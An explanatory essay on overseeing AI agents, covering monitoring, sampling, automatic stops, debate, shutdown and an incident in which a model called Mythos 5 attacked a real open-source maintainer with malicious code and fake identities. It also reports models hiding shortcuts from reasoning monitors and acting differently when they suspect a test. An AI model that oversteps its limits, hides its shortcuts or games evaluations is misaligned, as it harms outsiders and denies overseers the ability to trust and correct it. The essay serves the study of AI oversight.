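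Reviewers who skip an agent's written reasoning also lose evidence. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, argues that manual checking is unlikely to scale as agents' work grows more complex, and tests a second model as the reviewer. That model caught 95% of cases of two common kinds of cheating on coding tasks when it could read the agent's reasoning, but only 60% when it saw just the agent's actions.

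People can also read a random sample. If they read a fraction f of an agent's work and the agent makes a certain mistake k times, the chance that they read at least one instance is:

1 − (1 − f)^k

With one reviewer per agent, f is 1/54. A mistake that the agent makes 100 times has about an 85% chance of appearing in the sample, but a mistake that it makes once has only a 2% chance. Sampling therefore suits an agent that fills in tax returns, where errors recur and the firm can correct them later. It is nearly useless against a single payment that empties an account. Sampling also works only if reviewers recognise a mistake when they read it and a short extract contains enough to reveal it. A company can improve its chances of catching a harmful payment by checking every large payment and sampling the rest.

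AI reviewers can read far more than people can. After Claude models gained access to outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first scan flagged 9.2 million records for signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. At ten minutes per record, that review would have taken one person about 800 working years. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and nothing else as serious. But an earlier, smaller AI search had missed one of the four because it overlooked the set of records containing it.

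When harmful actions are rare, even an accurate reviewer can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, ten of which are harmful. An AI reviewer that catches 99% of harmful actions and wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000 will raise about 1,010 alarms a day, of which about ten are real. At five minutes per alarm, eleven people could check them all. That takes far less work than reading every action, but staff who see a hundred false alarms for each real one may stop looking closely.

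### Stops that work at machine speed

On 6 May 2010 a US investment firm set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program based its sales on recent trading volume, regardless of price. Other programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to each other, which raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. According to a joint report by the two US market regulators, high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds while adding only about 200 to their holdings. The Dow Jones index fell by about 600 points in five minutes, and shares in some large companies briefly sold for a cent. Economists still disagree about how much of this "flash crash" the first program caused.

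No person could have stepped in fast enough, but a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Buyers came back, and the price began to recover.

Regulators then extended the idea to individual shares. From June 2010, exchanges paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved by 10% within five minutes. A separate rule halts the whole market for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls by 7% in a day, which happened four times in March 2020. People still decide when trading stops, but they do so in advance by choosing the threshold.

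Automatic stops suit markets because a program can monitor prices and a short pause usually does little harm. Even so, nearly 1,300 halts on 24 August 2015 made it hard for traders to value funds that held the paused shares. A lie in an agent's email, unlike a fall in price, doesn't show up in any single number that a program could monitor. An agent that runs a chemical plant or answers emergency calls also can't simply stop, so its operator needs a safe state to put it in or a person ready to take over.

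### Weaker judges and stronger agents

A supervisor has to understand an email to see that it is misleading, so an agent's quality becomes a problem when the agent understands the subject better than the supervisor does. One proposed solution is to have two strong models argue opposite sides in front of a weaker judge. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) tested this. Judges chose between two answers to a question about a story they couldn't read, while the debaters could read it and quote from it. Human judges were right 60% of the time without help and 88% after a debate. The accuracy of language-model judges rose from 48% to 76%.

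These judges could have understood the story if they had been given it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also tested weaker models as judges on problems in fields such as mathematics and logic, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. On these problems, debate had mixed results compared with letting the judge answer alone. This case is more worrying, because a supervisor of superhuman agents may have all the documents and still not follow the argument.

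A supervisor might also train a model that is stronger than itself. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI used a model about as capable as GPT-2 to label examples, including some wrongly, and trained GPT-4 on the labels. They measured the result like this:

share of gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is GPT-4's score after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 84% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered 80% of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. On standard language tasks, the best method recovered nearly 80% even with the weakest supervisor. But when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, ordinary training recovered only about 10%. Predicting preferences is much closer to what a developer needs to train an agent to behave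 as people want.

In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues studied how well weaker models oversee stronger ones as the gap between them widens. They used four games and rated the models on an Elo scale, as in chess. They estimated that an overseer rated 400 points lower would succeed in about 52% of debates, but only 14% of games of Mafia (where players look for hidden traitors), 10% of searches for a flaw planted in code, and 9% of war games. A chess player rated 400 points below an opponent can also expect to score about 9%, so being the overseer gave the weaker model no advantage in the war games.

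Formal proof is the main exception, because software can check it. A person checking 400 lines an hour would need more than 20 years to read the 17 million lines of the first Riemann proof, but the proof passed Lean's checks by the next day. People only have to trust the checker and make sure that the theorem is stated correctly. The method also works for programs. In 2009 Australian researchers completed a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The proof took about 200,000 lines for a program of about 8,700, and agents could now make such work much cheaper. A company could demand a proof that a payment program never exceeds its limit. But the method requires a precise specification, and nobody knows how to write one for something like a fair divorce settlement.

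### Switching off many copies

An operator can stop one copy of an agent in a second, but stopping every copy is harder because someone has to know where they all are, and companies may have come to depend on them. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, regulators around the world grounded the whole fleet of nearly 400 in March 2019 because every aircraft shared the suspect design. US airlines carried no passengers on them for more than 21 months and coped partly by using other aircraft. Copies of a model also share faults. A hospital that used one model for its appointments, prescriptions and night-time calls would need spare staff or a different model before it could safely switch that one off.

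Running many copies of an agent also makes it less clear who should act on a problem. Each agent in a team may leave it to the others, and the people who run the team can do the same. A company can reduce this risk by giving one named employee the authority to stop the entire fleet without asking anyone.

An agent might itself have reasons to accept or resist a shutdown. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues studied this in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Suppose an agent wants to help its user but isn't sure what the user wants. It believes that a plan has a probability p of bringing the user 10 units of benefit and otherwise costs the user 10. If it acts at once, the expected benefit is:

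10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

If it lets the user decide, the user allows good plans and stops bad ones, but makes the wrong choice with probability e. The expected benefit is then:

10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10p − 10e

When an agent thinks its plan is more likely to be right than wrong, it should let the user decide if the user is less likely to be wrong than it is (e < 1 − p). An agent that is 60% sure of its plan should defer to anyone who errs less than 40% of the time, but one that is 99% sure should defer only to someone who errs less than 1% of the time. An agent that reasoned this way would have less reason to accept correction as its judgement improved, or as it became overconfident. Today's models don't run this calculation, and developers can train them to accept a shutdown even when they disagree with it. People have to test whether models trained this way still accept a shutdown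 during a long and difficult task.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models in 122 runs of a hacking exercise, in which agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI gave the agents open internet access, mainly to download tools, and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, across ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same count of runs.

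In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases only people's vigilance had prevented it.

The agents' unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, and AISI noticed them on 28 July, when a general security alert flagged unusual data leaving one of its systems. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents while they worked. It stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Stopping the agents was much easier than noticing what they were doing, because they were running on AISI's own machines. Cleaning up took longer, and AISI had to work with GitHub, which hosts the project, to remove what the agents had left behind. One agent had posted public messages offering to collaborate with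 others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

The test conditions explain part of this behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the exercise look unsolvable by permitted means, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. But agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the exercise properly.

The agents also had much more access than the exercise required. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access each time. But such limits can fail by accident. In the four incidents that Anthropic investigated, Claude was told in the test instructions that it had no internet access, but a set-up error had connected it to the real internet.

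A limit on what an agent can do is valuable because it works however clever the agent is. Suppose each copy can spend at most $500 a day, and a company takes three days to notice a problem. One copy can then waste at most $1,500, but a thousand copies can waste $1.5 million. The company therefore needs a limit for the whole fleet as well as for each copy. It can also reduce the possible loss by detecting problems faster, since halving the detection time would halve the loss.

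### Tests that agents recognise

A safety test measures an agent at one moment. An agent that has kept notes for six months may no longer behave as it did when it passed. A company that retrains its model every two hours, as Cursor did, would produce 84 new versions during a week-long test. The result is also misleading if the agent detects that it is being tested and behaves differently because of it.

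Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise, and how often it correctly stated in its reasoning that its tools were returning made-up results.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that tool results were made up |
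|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

GPT-6 Astra's 32% may overstate the danger, because the model might have been more careful if it had thought real people were at risk. The low figures may understate it, because Anthropic's newer models often suspected the exercise was testing whether they would respect limits. Mythos 5 considered this in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests. For example, if a model misbehaved in 20% of real jobs but never when it suspected a test, its failure rate in testing would depend on how often it recognised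 tests. If it suspected 95% of them, testers would see a failure rate of just 1%.

GPT-5.5 made no attacks, but it might if practical obstacles disappeared. When it held back, it mostly cited those obstacles instead of harm to others.

Asking a model what it thinks of an action is no substitute for watching what it does. Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the July attack in a simulation, starting just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They edited the model's summary of its work to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four of these, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run they observed. Adding a section with instructions not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs.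 Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked even though they said, when questioned separately, that doing so would cause harm.

### Reading an agent's reasoning

Supervisors can read the written reasoning of today's models, an advantage that no manager has with employees, but it helps only if the text reflects why the agent acts. Mythos 5 often claimed that the maintainer was simulated, and sometimes supported this by pointing out that the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, although human programmers who use Claude keep such files too. Anthropic calls this pattern biased reasoning and found it, in varying degrees, across its own four incidents. An AI reviewer that accepts the agent's excuse will let the action through. Järviniemi and colleagues report that this is why Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in the company's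 own incident.

Training can make the reasoning even less informative. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) examines a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to earn a high score without doing the task as intended. According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

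Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. If the 26% increase means that the model took 126 shortcuts for every 100 at the start, the number of unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the penalty didn't cover the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so penalising the reasoning probably caused the change. This was a small run that didn't produce a released model, and the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the result as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. That policy is sensible, but it means developers who want to keep seeing bad reasoning have to avoid the obvious way of correcting it, which is to penalise it.

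### What overseers can do with software

People can pause an AI agent in the middle of a sentence, record everything it writes, and run it again from the same point with one fact changed, which they could never do with a human suspect. A rerun can test, for example, whether a warning would have prevented an attack. Järviniemi and colleagues used this method on the July attack. AISI has also searched about 40,000 old records, containing nearly four million messages, for similar behaviour that it might have missed (iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*).

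Researchers can also look inside the model. In 2024 a team at Anthropic studied models the company had trained to misbehave when given a particular signal, and built a simple detector from the models' internal states. Given one case where the model was about to misbehave and one where it wasn't, the detector identified which was which more than 99% of the time. However, the company had planted the misbehaviour deliberately, and a detector might do worse on problems that arise on their own.

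Overseers can also use the five advantages. An AI reviewer that takes half a second to check a payment barely delays it. A company can run a copy of the reviewer for every agent it wants to watch, have another system compare all the logs, and send a description of a new attack to every copy the same evening. Quality is the hardest to match, because the only system as good as the best agent may be another copy of it, which could share its blind spots. Genewein and colleagues expect today's AI abilities to become very cheap, except in contests such as cyber-defence, where each side may need the best models available. An older, cheaper model can therefore check routine invoices, but may be a poor match for an agent working against its overseers.

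Overseers often get several chances to catch such an agent. If an attack takes ten steps and a reviewer has a 20% chance of noticing each one, the chance of catching it before it is complete is 89% (1 − 0.8^10). The July attack took many steps, so live monitoring might well have stopped it sooner. But the 89% figure is correct only if the chance of noticing each step is independent of whether the reviewer missed earlier ones. A reviewer that believes at the first step that the maintainer is simulated will probably still believe it at later steps.

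### Pressure to drop the checks

Even if human checks work, they may not last. Carlsmith argues that competition will push companies and governments to remove people from decisions, because human checks are slow and expensive. Suppose an AI system settles insurance claims for $1 each, and having a person check each one adds $20. One claim in 1,000 goes badly wrong, which costs the insurer $5,000 unless someone catches it. Dropping the check saves $20 per claim but adds only $5 in expected losses, so an insurer that keeps it will struggle to match the prices of competitors that don't.

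That may be a reasonable trade if the insurer bears the whole cost. But if each bad decision also costs the customer $45,000, the total expected loss is $50 per claim, well above the $20 cost of the check. The insurer still saves money by dropping the check, because customers pay for most of the harm.

Assigning a person to supervise a machine doesn't guarantee that the person will pay attention. In October 2017 Uber cut the crew of its self-driving test cars from two people to one. The following March one of the cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and investigators found that the operator had been looking at a phone for about a third of the trip. The car had driven itself without incident for most of that time, and it's very hard for anyone to keep watching the road when nothing goes wrong.

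Rules that apply to every competitor can reduce this pressure. During the flash crash, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in many falling shares, but sellers could send their orders to exchanges that had not slowed. Rules adopted afterwards require all US exchanges to pause trading in a share at the same time, so none loses business to another by pausing.
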